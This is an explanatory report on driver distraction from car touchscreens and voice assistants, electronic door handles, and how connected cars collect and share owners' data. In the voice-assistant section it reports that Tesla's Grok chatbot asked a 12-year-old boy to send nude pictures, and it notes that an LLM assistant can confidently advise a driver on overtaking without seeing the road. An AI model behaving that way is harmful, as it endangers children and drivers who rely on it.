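A driver can find a knob by touch and feel it click without looking away from the road. On a flat screen, drivers "can't feel their way to a control; they have to look", according to the University of Washington's *Drivers struggle to multitask when using dashboard touch screens, study finds* (2025). They usually have to look again to check that the touch worked. Researchers distinguish the visual load of looking away, the manual load of taking a hand off the wheel, and the mental load of thinking about the menu. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 61 metres during a two-second look at the screen.

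NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines for built-in screens also set two seconds as the limit for a single glance away from the road. All the glances needed for one task should total no more than 12 seconds.

### Two track tests in Sweden

In summer 2022, the magazine Vi Bilägare timed drivers doing four tasks on an airfield at a steady 110 km/h. They warmed the car by switching on the heated seat and defroster and raising the temperature two degrees; turned on the radio and found a station; reset the trip computer; and dimmed the instruments and turned off the centre screen. They had time to learn each car's controls first. The magazine tested eleven new cars and a 2005 Volvo V70, which had ordinary buttons. Vi Bilägare's *Touchscreens in cars are moving in the wrong direction* reports a repeat of the test in 2026 with ten new cars and a 2016 Volvo V60.

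| Car and year of test | Controls | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo V70 from 2005 (2022) | Large buttons | 10 s | 306 m |
| Dacia Sandero (2022) | Touchscreen with few functions | 14 s | 413 m |
| Volvo C40 (2022) | Touchscreen | 14 s | 417 m |
| Volvo XC60 (2026) | Touchscreen | 16 s | 485 m |
| Tesla Model 3 (2022) | Almost everything on the touchscreen | 24 s | 718 m |
| Volvo V60 from 2016 (2026) | Many small buttons and menus | 28 s | 863 m |
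| Mazda CX-60 (2026) | 50 buttons, touchscreen locked while moving | 37 s | 1,137 m |
| MG Marvel R (2022) | Very large touchscreen | 45 s | 1,372 m |

The old V70 easily did best, though it also had less to control. By 2016 Volvo had fit many more functions into smaller buttons and menus, which were much slower to use than its newer touchscreen. According to IT之家's Chinese report on the test, *瑞典测试揭示：人机交互设计比屏幕、实体按键更影响驾驶专注度* (2026), Mazda had locked the touchscreen in moving cars for safety, so drivers had to do everything with the buttons and took longer than in any other car that year.

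Several of the worst features had little to do with the choice between screens and buttons. Volkswagen and Seat had left the touch-sensitive heating controls below the screen unlit to save money, so drivers could not see them at night. The screen of the 2026 Mercedes CLA took 19 seconds to respond after the driver unlocked the car. Only the Mercedes and Volvo screens responded to thick leather gloves, which matters in a Swedish winter.

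Vi Bilägare reports that the average distance rose from 756 metres in 2022 to 813 in 2026, or about two extra seconds. The choice of cars could explain the whole increase. The 2022 average leaves out the old V70, and leaving out the MG as well would have lowered that average by two seconds. The figures therefore do not support the magazine's description of the increase as a worrying trend.

The test also measured only how long the tasks took, not where the driver was looking. Someone turning a dial in the Mazda may have watched the road for much of the 37 seconds. Only two people drove each car, and both had practised, so the results are weak evidence of how long a driver would take in an unfamiliar hired car, or after a software update had moved the defroster button.

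The American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports reached nearly the opposite ranking. According to CarExpert's *Mazda overtakes Volvo in new safety testing report*, it put Mazda first for safety and marked Volvo down for "distracting controls". It gave its lowest usability score to Volvo's small electric EX30, which the Swedes did not test in either year. But Mazda's redesigned 2026 CX-5 has almost every major control on the screen, and Consumer Reports gives this as a reason to pause before buying one. Mazda argues in Motor1's *Mazda Claims Big Touchscreens Are Actually Safer Than Buttons* that a large display at eye level keeps everything the driver needs in one place. Screen height does matter, since in 2022 the driver had to look down by as much as 56 degrees to see the bottom of a screen, compared with 20 degrees in a Mercedes GLB.

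### Simulator studies

In *Interacting with Android Auto and Apple CarPlay when driving* (2020), Ramnath, Kinnear and colleagues at TRL, the UK's Transport Research Laboratory, tested interfaces that show a phone's apps on the car's screen. Twenty Android users and twenty Apple users each drove a 15-minute simulated route three times: once with no extra tasks, once using voice commands and once using touch. In the voice and touch drives, they chose music, set destinations, dealt with text messages and made a call. Four times in each drive, a red bar appeared above the road and they had to flash their lights as quickly as possible.

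Choosing a song by touch lengthened reaction times by 57% with CarPlay and 53% with Android Auto. In earlier TRL studies on the same route, a hand-held call lengthened them by 46% and texting by 35%, and alcohol at the legal limit had less effect than any of these. Ramnath and colleagues advise some caution in comparing the results, because the earlier studies used different drivers and a different way of responding. Drivers using the touchscreens slowed down, but not enough to make up for their poorer control of the car. They also underestimated how long they had looked away from the road.

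Nearly every touch task required drivers to look away for more than 12 seconds in total. *Apple CarPlay and Android Auto infotainment systems weaken reactions* (2020), from the European road-safety group ETSC, reports a maximum of 16 seconds, equivalent to travelling more than 500 metres at 70 mph. The study added up separate glances, so the driver almost certainly looked back at the road within that distance.

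Shen, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Touchscreens in Motion*, a study by the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute, measured how driving and screen use affect each other. Sixteen people drove through a simulated city while tapping circles on a tablet beside the steering wheel. Some of the time they also had to repeat numbers they had heard a few steps earlier, which imitates the mental effort of heavy traffic. The cars strayed 42% further from the centre of the lane once the drivers began using the screen. Tapping suffered even more. The researchers measured it with Fitts' law, a formula for the time T that a person needs to hit a target:

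T = a + b × log₂(A/W + 1)

A is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. The logarithm gives the difficulty of the movement in bits. People who tapped without driving managed 5.78 bits per second, compared with 2.42 for drivers and 2.01 for drivers doing the hardest memory task.

Suppose a button is one centimetre wide and 20 centimetres from the driver's hand, a difficulty of 4.4 bits. At those rates, hitting it takes about 0.8 seconds when not driving, 1.8 seconds while driving and 2.2 seconds while driving with a lot to think about. Doubling the button's width cuts the 1.8 seconds to 1.4. A control three menus deep needs at least three such taps, and the driver also has to read each menu.

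The participants were 26 years old on average, and six of the sixteen drove once a month or less. More experienced drivers might cope better. A bigger limitation is that neither study included a dashboard with knobs. The studies compare using a touchscreen while driving with just driving, and reaching for a knob also distracts drivers.

These studies are more useful as guides to design. Shen and colleagues recommend menus with fewer steps and a warning when the driver looks away too long. *Designing Touchscreen Menu Interfaces for In-Vehicle Infotainment Systems* (Louveton, McCall and Engel, 2024) compares eight menu layouts, from deep and narrow to shallow and broad. It concludes that designers have to consider the layout together with whether the driver is reading, searching or memorising. It also cites earlier findings that scrolling lists distract drivers more than structured menus. *A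 Framework for Adapting In-Car Touchscreen Interfaces*, by Hwang, Shen and colleagues, proposes screens that adapt to the driver. Bigger buttons in heavy traffic would probably help, as long as they stay where the driver expects them.

### Evidence from crashes

Researchers have filmed thousands of ordinary drivers to find out what they were doing before a crash. NHTSA published a reanalysis of one such project, the 100-Car Study. It found that looking away from the road for two seconds or more within a six-second period multiplied the odds of a crash or near-crash by 1.6. A task that took more than two glances or more than two button presses multiplied the odds by 2.3, compared with 1.4 for a shorter one.

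A larger project monitored more than 3,000 American drivers between 2010 and 2013. IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* (2015), from an insurer-funded research institute, found that using in-vehicle systems such as the radio or heating significantly raised the odds of a crash. Handling a phone multiplied the odds by about five. These figures are not adjusted for differences between drivers or roads. Of the 1,465 crashes, 42% were tyre strikes such as bumping a kerb, 7% were in the most severe category and none was fatal.

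ETSC's *Mobile use at the wheel doubles crash risk* (2016) reports another American analysis from the same project, in which tasks that take the eyes off the road, including using touchscreen menus, more than doubled the risk of a crash. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, considers this analysis stronger than earlier work because it counted 905 actual crashes and left out near-crashes.

All of this supports the two-second limit and shows that fiddling with any control is risky. But because most cars on the road in 2010–13 had buttons for the heating and radio, the results do not show whether screens have increased the risk.

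Police records are even less useful. According to IIHS's *Distracted driving*, distraction's recorded share of US crash deaths is 8%, almost certainly an underestimate, since drivers rarely volunteer that they were on the phone. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) compared police reports with data from safe-driving apps and found that police missed at least six out of seven cases of phone use. The apps also miss some use. According to Carrier Management (2026), they cannot detect someone using CarPlay or Android Auto, because the phone's own screen stays locked.

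Carmakers are in a better position to find out, because their cars can record every touch on the screen. Insurers could also compare claims for the last Mazda CX-5 with buttons and the first one without. Mazda changed other things in the same redesign, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of removing the buttons, but it would address the question more directly than anything published so far.

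### Voice assistants

In the TRL study, using voice commands instead of the screen helped drivers keep their eyes on the road. Their glances stayed within NHTSA's limits, and they missed no more red bars than when they were just driving. Their reactions were still slower in some tasks, by about as much as with texting or a hands-free call. Most said they normally used touch instead.

Older voice systems recognized a fixed set of commands. Newer ones use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Mercedes-Benz began trying ChatGPT in American cars in 2023, Volkswagen introduced it in Europe in 2024, and Tesla added Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in 2025. At first these models controlled very little. In Volkswagen's design, the ordinary voice system still handled the heating and navigation and passed only the questions it could not answer to ChatGPT. Grok could not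 control any of a Tesla's functions at launch, although Tesla later let it set destinations.

Drivers can use Google's Gemini Live in many makes of car through Android Auto. For *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 people to talk to Gemini Live while driving around a town in Maryland. A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver had to press a switch in response. The more vibrations a driver misses, the less attention they have to spare.

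| Task while driving | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions on the screen | 29% | 0.58 s |
| Hands-free phone call | 43% | 0.60 s |
| One question to Gemini Live | 45% | 0.70 s |
| Longer conversation with Gemini Live | 43% | 0.63 s |
| Memorising words while doing sums | 52% | 0.48 s |

In a study by Monk and colleagues, talking to Gemini Live while driving took about as much attention as a phone call, and did not take more as the conversation went on. They say this supports the safe use of such assistants in cars. Two of the five researchers work for Google, and the other three work for Exponent, the consultancy that Cruise hired after its San Francisco crash. The route avoided motorways, and all the participants already used voice assistants at least three times a week. The longer conversations also failed NHTSA's test, which requires at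 least 85% of participants to look away from the road for no more than 12 seconds in total. Monk and colleagues argue that the total matters less when drivers look back at the road for about seven seconds between glances.

Their conclusion depends on phone calls being safe. They cite several studies of filmed drivers in which conversation did not raise the risk of a crash. In the IIHS analysis, however, simply talking on a phone significantly raised the odds of a crash once tyre strikes were left out. That result did not separate hands-free calls from others, so it is still unclear whether hands-free calls are safe.

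Conversation may help a bored or tired driver. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), people kept a steadier speed and lane position with a ChatGPT-based assistant than in two comparison conditions. They also asked it for driving advice, in one case whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead. A language model that cannot see the road may answer such questions confidently, and bad advice would not register as a failure in a study of glances and reaction times.

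A voice assistant can produce harmful output unrelated to driving. In October 2025 a Toronto mother told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that Grok, the chatbot in her family's Tesla, had asked her 12-year-old son to send nude pictures during a chat about footballers. The chatbot was designed for adults with phones, but anyone in the car could use it.

### Games and advertisements

Tesla at first let people play games on the centre screen only when the car was parked. In December 2020, an update also allowed some games while the car was moving. Players had to confirm that they were passengers, but the driver could see and touch the screen just as easily. NHTSA acted quickly once it knew about the feature, but that was a year later. It opened an investigation covering about 580,000 cars, and Tesla locked the games in moving cars with another update.

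In early 2025 some Jeep owners complained that an advertisement for an extended warranty filled the screen when they stopped. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, said a software fault had stopped the opt-out from working in some cars. The advertisement was probably more of a nuisance than a danger, because it appeared when the cars were stationary. But it shows that a carmaker that controls the screen after the sale can use it for its own benefit at the driver's expense.

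### Rules, ratings and the return of buttons

ISO 26262 doesn't cover a control that works but distracts the driver, because nothing has malfunctioned, so the limits have to come from elsewhere. In the United States they come mainly from NHTSA's guidelines, which are voluntary. The guidelines' 12-second limit on total time looking away from the road is lenient. The new cars in the 2022 Swedish test needed about 25 seconds for four tasks, or about six seconds each, and even the slowest, the MG, averaged only 11 seconds per task. A driver who never looked up would still have stayed within the limit on average. The two-second limit on single glances is stricter for such short tasks.

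Carmakers had earlier set themselves a limit of 20 seconds per task. According to Monk and colleagues, nobody has directly linked either total to crashes. NHTSA planned later guidelines for voice systems but has not published them.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe safety ratings of up to five stars, began rewarding physical controls in 2026. According to MotorBiscuit, a car needs physical controls for the indicators, hazard lights, wipers, horn and emergency call to get five stars. That may overstate the requirement, since the ratings add up points from many tests. None of the tasks in the Swedish test is on the list, so a car could earn full marks for its controls even if the driver had to use a menu to turn on the defroster. Haghani reports that ANCAP, the equivalent programme in Australia and New Zealand, is also asking carmakers to bring back buttons for important controls,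 including the headlights and wipers.

Neither programme can keep a car off the market, but makers advertise their star ratings and dislike losing stars. China's industry ministry went further in early 2026, proposing a compulsory standard that would require physical controls for functions such as the indicators, hazard lights and gear selection.

Some makers had already decided to return to physical controls. Volkswagen announced in 2025 that its future models would have buttons for the volume, heating, fans and hazard lights. ArenaEV's *A new study shows how bad touchscreen-centric car controls are* reports that Audi also intends to bring back hardware controls for the most common functions. Customers' complaints probably influenced these decisions more than crash statistics did, because there were hardly any such statistics.

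### Doors that need electricity

An ordinary door handle pulls a cable or rod that releases the latch. An electronic handle or button signals a control unit, and a small motor opens the latch. This design lets handles lie flush with the door, which looks tidy and slightly reduces drag. It can also make a car safer, for instance by keeping the door shut while a cyclist passes.

The motor in an electronic door handle usually runs on the car's 12-volt system, even in an electric car with a much larger battery for driving. If the 12-volt battery runs down, or a crash cuts its wiring, the handle stops working. Most cars with these handles have a backup mechanical release inside. In a Tesla, the front release is a lever near the window switches, but the rear release may be under a mat or behind a cover, and some Model Ys have no rear release. Passengers who have never needed the release are unlikely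 to find it in smoke. A rescuer outside may have to break a window.

Electronic locks have also trapped people in cars from traditional carmakers. In 2015, a 72-year-old Texan and his dog died from heat in a 2007 Chevrolet Corvette after a loose battery cable disabled its electronic locks. The car had a manual release on the floor beside the seat.

In September 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 174,000 Tesla Model Ys from 2021. It had received nine complaints of outside handles that stopped working, apparently because of low battery voltage. Typically a parent got out and then could not reach a child in the back, and in four cases the parents broke a window. In December the agency began examining a petition about 179,000 Model 3s from 2022, filed by an owner who argued that the emergency release was hidden and unlabelled. Opening an inquiry does not mean the agency has found a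 defect.

Also in December 2025, Bloomberg counted at least 15 deaths over about a decade in which occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a Tesla that had crashed and caught fire. Some of these people may have died of their injuries even if the doors had opened, and a hard impact can jam a mechanical door too. Estimating the handles' effect would require a comparison with similar crashes in cars with ordinary handles, which nobody appears to have made. Still, an electronic handle can fail when a crash cuts its power, and a cable that works without power is a cheap precaution.

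China has made that precaution compulsory. Under a standard that its industry ministry published in February 2026, every side door must have a mechanical release both inside and outside. The rule applies to newly approved models from 1 January 2027, and makers have until 2029 to change models that already have approval. It does not cover cars already on the road. Makers can update the software in those cars to warn of a weak battery sooner or unlock the doors after a crash, but a mechanical release has to be physically installed.

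## What data do cars collect, and who receives it?

A recent car can record where it goes, how hard its driver brakes and, in many models, what its cameras see. Most of this data goes to the carmaker, which decides who else gets it, and owners see little of what is sent. The best-documented harm comes from General Motors, which sold driving records that insurers used to raise premiums. The same sensors can also prevent crashes, and a camera that detects a sleepy driver does not have to send any data out of the car.

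### From the sensors to the maker

A satellite receiver provides the car's position. Sensors for the brakes, airbags and stability control measure speed, deceleration and seat-belt use. Outside cameras film the road for parking and lane keeping, and some cars also have a camera facing the driver. Microphones pick up voice commands, and a paired phone may pass on its contacts and call list.

The telematics unit, the part that failed in the Jeep update, collects the readings the carmaker has chosen and sends them to the carmaker's servers. Small programs control what it collects and how often. The carmaker can switch on more of these programs after the sale, so a car may start sending data it did not send when new.

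| Data | Use to the driver | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Navigation, emergency help, finding a stolen car | Data brokers, advertisers, police |
| Speed, braking, seat-belt use | Brakes, airbags, finding faults | Insurers, usually through data brokers |
| Outside cameras | Parking, lane keeping, emergency braking | Teams that train driving software, police |
| Cabin camera | Warning a tired or distracted driver | The same teams, if images leave the car |
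| Microphones | Voice commands, hands-free calls | Suppliers of the voice software |
| The maker's phone app | Unlocking, heating and finding the car | Advertising and analytics companies |

Data brokers buy personal records from many companies and resell them, often combined into profiles. Police can buy such records from brokers or demand them from the carmaker. In 2024 the US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey reported that eight carmakers, including Toyota and Volkswagen, would hand over location data in response to a subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval. Five others, including General Motors, required a warrant.

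In some places, car owners can ask the manufacturer for a copy of their data. Gillespie and Wilson's *Investigating the Datafication of Your Car* describes the first three replies they collected. Hyundai's file on a Genesis GV60 included marketing data on the owner's income, ethnicity and religion, and the street addresses where a remote command to lock the doors or charge the car had failed. Tesla's file on a Model 3 recorded pedal use millisecond by millisecond and every request from the phone app, but contained no locations. Toyota's file on a Subaru that shares Toyota's technology contained less than the researchers expected. It is hard to tell how much these differences reflect what each company collects and how much they reflect what it chose to disclose.

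### Reading the policies and watching the traffic

The best-known survey of the industry is a 2023 review by the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser. According to *What data does my car collect about me*, the foundation's researchers spent more than 600 hours on the privacy policies of 25 car brands and gave all 25 its warning label. Nineteen brands said they could sell personal data, and 22 mentioned drawing inferences about people from what they had collected. Some policies listed genetic information and sexual activity among the types of data.

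Gillespie and Wilson point out that a privacy policy is a poor guide to what a car does. Lawyers may write it broadly enough to permit almost anything, so a policy that mentions sexual activity does not show that any car has recorded it. A policy can also leave things out. General Motors stated in its policy that it did not sell driving or location data, in years when California's investigators say it was doing so. Mozilla Foundation calls its own findings a best case because it could report only what companies said they would do.

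In September 2026, a team at Northeastern University published a study that measured cars' data traffic directly. According to Walford's *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars* (2026), the researchers put 21 cars from model years 2022 to 2025, one at a time, in a tent that blocked radio signals. They connected each car to their own Wi-Fi and logged where it sent data. They accepted all the terms shown on screen and also tested 30 of the carmakers' phone apps.

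Nineteen of the 21 cars contacted at least one outside company, according to *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies* (James, 2026). The Cadillac Lyriq, Chevrolet Blazer, Lucid Air and two Teslas contacted the most advertising and analytics firms. A Buick Envista contacted none, although General Motors also makes the Cadillac and Chevrolet. A connected car therefore does not need advertiser tracking to work.

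Of the 30 car apps examined, 28 sent data to at least one advertising or analytics company. Seven sent data that could identify a person: four from General Motors and one each from Honda, Nissan and Lincoln (Smalley, 2026, *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says*). These seven apps sent the vehicle identification number (VIN), which is unique to each car, with an email address or a location. A company that already has a profile under that email address can then add the car to it.

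Carmakers replied that owners had opted in and that contracts barred many recipients from using or selling the data for their own benefit. Honda told one supplier to delete the location data it had received. The contracts may well matter, because some recipients supply the software that runs the car's screen and need data to run it. Outsiders can't check whether the recipients follow the contracts.

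The method also has limits. Encryption hid the contents of much of the traffic, so the study shows where the data went more clearly than what it contained. A car might send other data only over its own mobile connection, which the tent blocked. The researchers also could not see what a carmaker passes on from its own servers, which is how General Motors sold its customers' driving records.

### General Motors and Smart Driver

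General Motors has offered OnStar, a service that can summon help after a crash, since 1996. In 2016 it began enrolling owners in Smart Driver, an OnStar feature that gave feedback on their driving and awarded badges for good habits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, describes how this worked in its complaint, *In the Matter of General Motors LLC*. General Motors settled, so no trial has tested the agency's account.

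Most owners enrolled in Smart Driver at the dealership while buying the car. The first screen asked them to accept the OnStar terms. Anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that declining would switch off all services, including the automatic call for help after a crash. The second screen offered Smart Driver together with unrelated alerts about tyre pressure, oil changes and theft, and owners had to accept or refuse both together. The third screen summarised the owner's choices and listed "Notifications" but not Smart Driver, so a customer who took a printout home could not have learned from it that they had enrolled.

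Dealers had reasons to rush customers through enrolment. State prosecutors alleged that General Motors ranked dealers by enrolment and that staff could earn bonuses for signing customers up (Smalley, 2026, *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*). The company also wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that they were not enrolled. It later removed them without admitting the mistake, and allegedly did not retrieve the data it had already sold.

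Two programs on the telematics unit collected the data. One sent the car's position, speed and direction every three seconds from the moment the ignition came on, along with a number that linked the points of each trip. That is 1,200 positions an hour, or 360,000 a year for someone who drives 300 hours a year. General Motors first ran this program for its own purposes but by 2018 wanted mainly to make money from it, and expanded it from about 500,000 cars to roughly nine million. It licensed the data to Wejo, a British data company, and later to Jacobs, a consultancy. Both could pass the data on, with General Motors' approval, for planning roads, choosing shop sites and analysing outdoor advertising.

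The FTC notes that the contracts called for coordinates to six decimal places, which could locate a car to within 11 centimetres. Ordinary satellite receivers are not that accurate, so the last digits probably added little, but the data was still accurate enough to follow one owner around a hospital car park.

The second program ran only in cars enrolled in Smart Driver, and recorded events such as hard braking. It supplied two companies that compile reports on consumers for insurers:

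| | Verisk (contract from 2016) | LexisNexis (contract from 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Who was driving | Name, address, VIN | Name, address, email address, VIN |
| Trips | Trip number, mileage | Trip number, times, ignition on and off |
| Driving events | Hard braking, acceleration, speed over 80 mph | The same, and seat-belt use |

### What happened to insurance prices

A report typically covered six months of driving. Insurers that bought one could refuse a customer, cancel a policy or charge more, and many drivers learned of the reports only when an insurer wrote to explain its decision. Volvoikar (2026) describes a driver whose premium rose by 80% after General Motors shared 603 of her driving activities, though other factors can also raise a premium. Nobody has published an average increase for the drivers involved, and some careful drivers may have paid less.

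Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026) reports insurers' argument that monitoring lets them reward good driving with lower prices. The argument is reasonable when customers have agreed to be monitored. A driver who knows that hard braking costs money may leave a longer gap behind the car ahead. But Smart Driver's customers could not respond to a price they didn't know about, so selling their data in secret lost most of the possible safety benefit.

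The events were also crude measures of risk. General Motors stated on its enrolment screen that it counted rapid changes of speed "regardless of the cause", so someone who braked hard to avoid a child got the same mark as someone who had been tailgating. The speed record began at 80 mph (129 km/h), so it would miss a driver doing 60 mph past a school.

Californians were an exception in that the sales of driving data did not raise their premiums. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) concludes that this is probably because state law forbids insurers to set prices using driving data. Rules on collecting and selling the data had not stopped General Motors from selling the records of hundreds of thousands of Californians.

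### Penalties and promises

A Los Angeles prosecutor told the Times of San Diego (2026) that the case against General Motors began when one person asked for a report on the data held about them and found location records in it. The New York Times revealed the company's sales of driver data in March 2024. General Motors ended its contracts with Verisk and LexisNexis that month and closed its Smart Driver program in June.

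| Action against General Motors | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas lawsuit, August 2024 | The state wants up to $10,000 per offence and deletion of the data | Still running in late October 2026 |
| FTC order | No fine; five-year ban on giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies; 20 years of duties on consent, access and deletion | Announced January 2025, final January 2026 |
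| California settlement, May 2026 | $12.75 million; five-year ban on selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies; deletion of most stored data within 180 days | Subject to court approval when announced |
| 35 states and the District of Columbia, October 2026 | $220 million; consent before collecting or sharing; less collection; closer supervision of dealers | Settled |

The FTC order makes an exception for sending a car's location to emergency services, so its consent rule should not delay help after a crash.

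General Motors earned about $20 million nationwide from selling driver data to Verisk and LexisNexis, according to the California Attorney General. The states say GM sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, Law360 reported in *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. That is about $2 a driver. GM's two settlements with states total more than eleven times what these brokers paid, though the $20 million excludes income from Wejo and Jacobs. GM made $2.7 billion in 2025 and can bear the sum, but the settlements turn its sale of driving records into a clear loss.

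Other carmakers appear to have taken note of the $220 million settlement. Four days later, Ford promised not to sell its customers' driving data to data brokers or insurers (Gil, 2026, *Ford Promises Not to Sell Your Driving Data*). General Motors had once given its customers similar assurances. A public promise has some force in the United States because the FTC can treat breaking it as deception, but the agency first has to find out that the company broke it.

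### Tesla, Volkswagen and Honda

Drivers can also be harmed when their data is never sold. In April 2023 Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared images from customers' cars on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Tesla employed people to label such images so that its driving software could learn to recognise objects. Former employees described videos of crashes and of a naked man approaching a car. Tesla told customers that camera recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said the software they used could show where a recording had been made.

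Reuters relied on anonymous former staff and could not obtain any of the images, so it is uncertain how common the sharing was. Some of the people it interviewed saw nothing wrong with it. Still, the account shows that a carmaker can expose its customers to strangers even if it keeps their data from brokers.

In December 2024 the German magazine Der Spiegel revealed that Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had left data on about 800,000 electric cars unprotected in cloud storage for months. An informant alerted the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, which told the company. For about 460,000 cars the data included precise locations, in some cases to within ten centimetres, and it could be linked to owners' names. Cariad closed the gap quickly and said it had no sign that anyone else had accessed the data. It had collected the data to improve batteries and charging, a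 legitimate purpose that hardly requires a record of where each driver parks.

Exposures like Volkswagen's had happened before. Toyota leaked data on 2.15 million users between 2013 and 2023, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Records without names are not much safer. The FTC quotes a 2020 court filing in which the American carmakers' own association cited research finding that four random points in time and space identify a person with 95% accuracy.

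In a smaller case, California's privacy agency fined Honda's American subsidiary $632,500 in March 2025. Honda had demanded too much information from people who wanted to stop the sale of their data, and its website made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. It had also shared personal data with advertising companies without the contracts that state law requires. The agency did not accuse Honda of selling driving records. The case is mainly a warning that a legal right to opt out does little to protect people if it is hard to use.

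### Tracking a partner

A carmaker's phone app can show where a car is, lock it and sound its horn. The app helps owners find a parked car, but it also lets someone track a partner who has left them. *On the Road to Risk*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, identifies targets of domestic violence as facing greater risks from connected cars than most drivers do.

The New York Times reported in 2023 that a woman in Louisiana discovered her estranged husband could track her Mercedes through the car's app. She was making the payments and had a restraining order against him and a court's permission for sole use of the car, but Mercedes would not remove his access because he was the registered customer.

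The maker had designed its accounts around whoever signed the contract, and consent rules do not protect a driver when the person watching is the one who consented. A better design would show the driver who has remote access and let the driver end that access from inside the car. That could also help a thief, so the maker would need a way to check claims. California passed a law in 2024 that requires makers to end an abuser's access within two business days of a documented request.

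### Cameras that watch the driver

A camera pointed at the driver's face collects more intrusive data than any that General Motors sold, but it may also save the driver's life. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Chaos of Automotive Data Privacy* describes occupant-monitoring systems as vital for getting the most from driver assistance, and notes that some privacy advocates object to constant filming of the cabin.

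The camera usually sits on the steering column or near the instruments. Small lamps light the face with infrared, which works at night and is invisible to the driver. Software finds the eyes, nose and mouth in each image and works out which way the head and eyes are pointing. If the driver looks away for too long, the car sounds a warning. To detect sleepiness, many systems measure the share of time that the eyelids are at least 80% closed. A driver whose eyes are closed that far for nine seconds in a minute would score 15%.

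Some sunglasses block the infrared light that a driver-monitoring camera uses, and a hand or a scarf can hide the face. The camera also can't detect distraction when a driver is looking straight ahead but thinking about a phone call.

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a system that warns of drowsiness. The system can detect drowsiness from the driver's steering, so it doesn't need a camera. Since July 2026, every new car has also needed a distraction warning that tracks the driver's gaze. It must warn a driver who has been looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 110 km/h, a car travels 107 metres in 3.5 seconds. Both thresholds are more lenient than the two-second limit in NHTSA's guidelines for screens, presumably because drivers would switch off a system that warned them at every glance.

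The European regulation requires these two systems to work as a closed loop. They may not record continuously, and they must delete the data immediately after processing it. Third parties may not have access to the data at any time.

In 2021, the US Congress directed NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The law set no comparable limits on storing the data. NHTSA asked for comments on the technology in January 2024 but missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule, and the mandate has stalled.

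Accuracy is a large part of the problem. If drivers are drunk on 2,000 of every million trips, and a detector is right 99% of the time about both drunk and sober drivers, it would stop 1,980 drunk drivers and 9,980 sober ones. About five out of six people it stopped would be sober. A needless beep is a minor annoyance, but a car that won't start on a freezing night, or when someone is fleeing an attack, could lead to a death. A detector can therefore be accurate enough for a useful warning but not for an automatic block.

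The possible benefit is large too. Congress cited an IIHS estimate that such technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year, assuming it works and nearly every car has it.

Evidence for the distraction and drowsiness warnings is thinner. The European Commission expects its safety rules, which also require automatic braking, to prevent more than 25,000 deaths by 2038, but this is a forecast and does not separate out the effect of the driver warnings. In 2011 Hickman and Hanowski, at Virginia Tech, studied two American trucking companies that filmed their drivers during events such as hard braking and coached them afterwards. The rate of such events fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other, but the study did not measure crashes. The coaching also relied on a manager seeing the recordings, which European law would not allow with the required warning systems.

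### Does local processing remove the conflict?

Warnings to the driver can largely work with data that stays inside the car. The car needs data on where the driver is looking, but only for a few seconds, and no one outside needs it. EY and FIA's *GDPR application in the context of car connectivity* (2022), a study for the international federation of motoring organisations, recommends an industry-wide technical design that favours processing data inside the car and gives users control of it.

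Europe's emergency call system, an older example, detects a serious crash, calls for help and sends the location. It works without a subscription, and European law forbids carmakers from using it for constant tracking. General Motors' customers were told that they would lose automatic crash response if they refused the OnStar terms, but crash response does not require a car to report its position every three seconds.

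Some useful work needs data from many cars. A maker can't find a fault that appears in one car in 5,000 by looking at a single car, and teams training driving software want examples of rare events. Even then, the car can do much of the sorting itself. It might send only the ten seconds around a hard stop, with faces and number plates blurred. Or it might send only a count, without any video, such as how often its software reclassified an object, as Uber's software did before the Tempe crash.

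A software-defined vehicle that processes camera images locally today could start sending them out of the car after an update, and the owner would see no difference. To detect such a change, independent testers would have to repeat tests like Northeastern's after major updates, ideally including the car's own mobile connection. The limit in European law also covers only the required warning systems. If the maker uses the same camera for video calls or to record a break-in, only general data protection law applies.

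### What the law limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to cars as it does to phones. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a contract, and must collect no more than its stated purpose requires. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, advised carmakers to process data inside the car wherever possible. It also said that a separate rule covering phones applies to connected cars, so companies generally need consent to read data from a car unless they need that data to provide a service the user has asked for.

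The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the owner or lessee of a connected product access to the data it generates and the right to have the maker send that data to another company. An owner can, for example, have the data sent to an independent garage to diagnose a fault. This addresses a complaint in the EY and FIA study that carmakers' conditions kept independent firms out of the market. But an insurer could also offer a discount to owners who share their driving data, and owners who refuse might end up paying more. The GDPR still applies to personal data in such transfers, but it does not stop people from agreeing to unfavourable terms.

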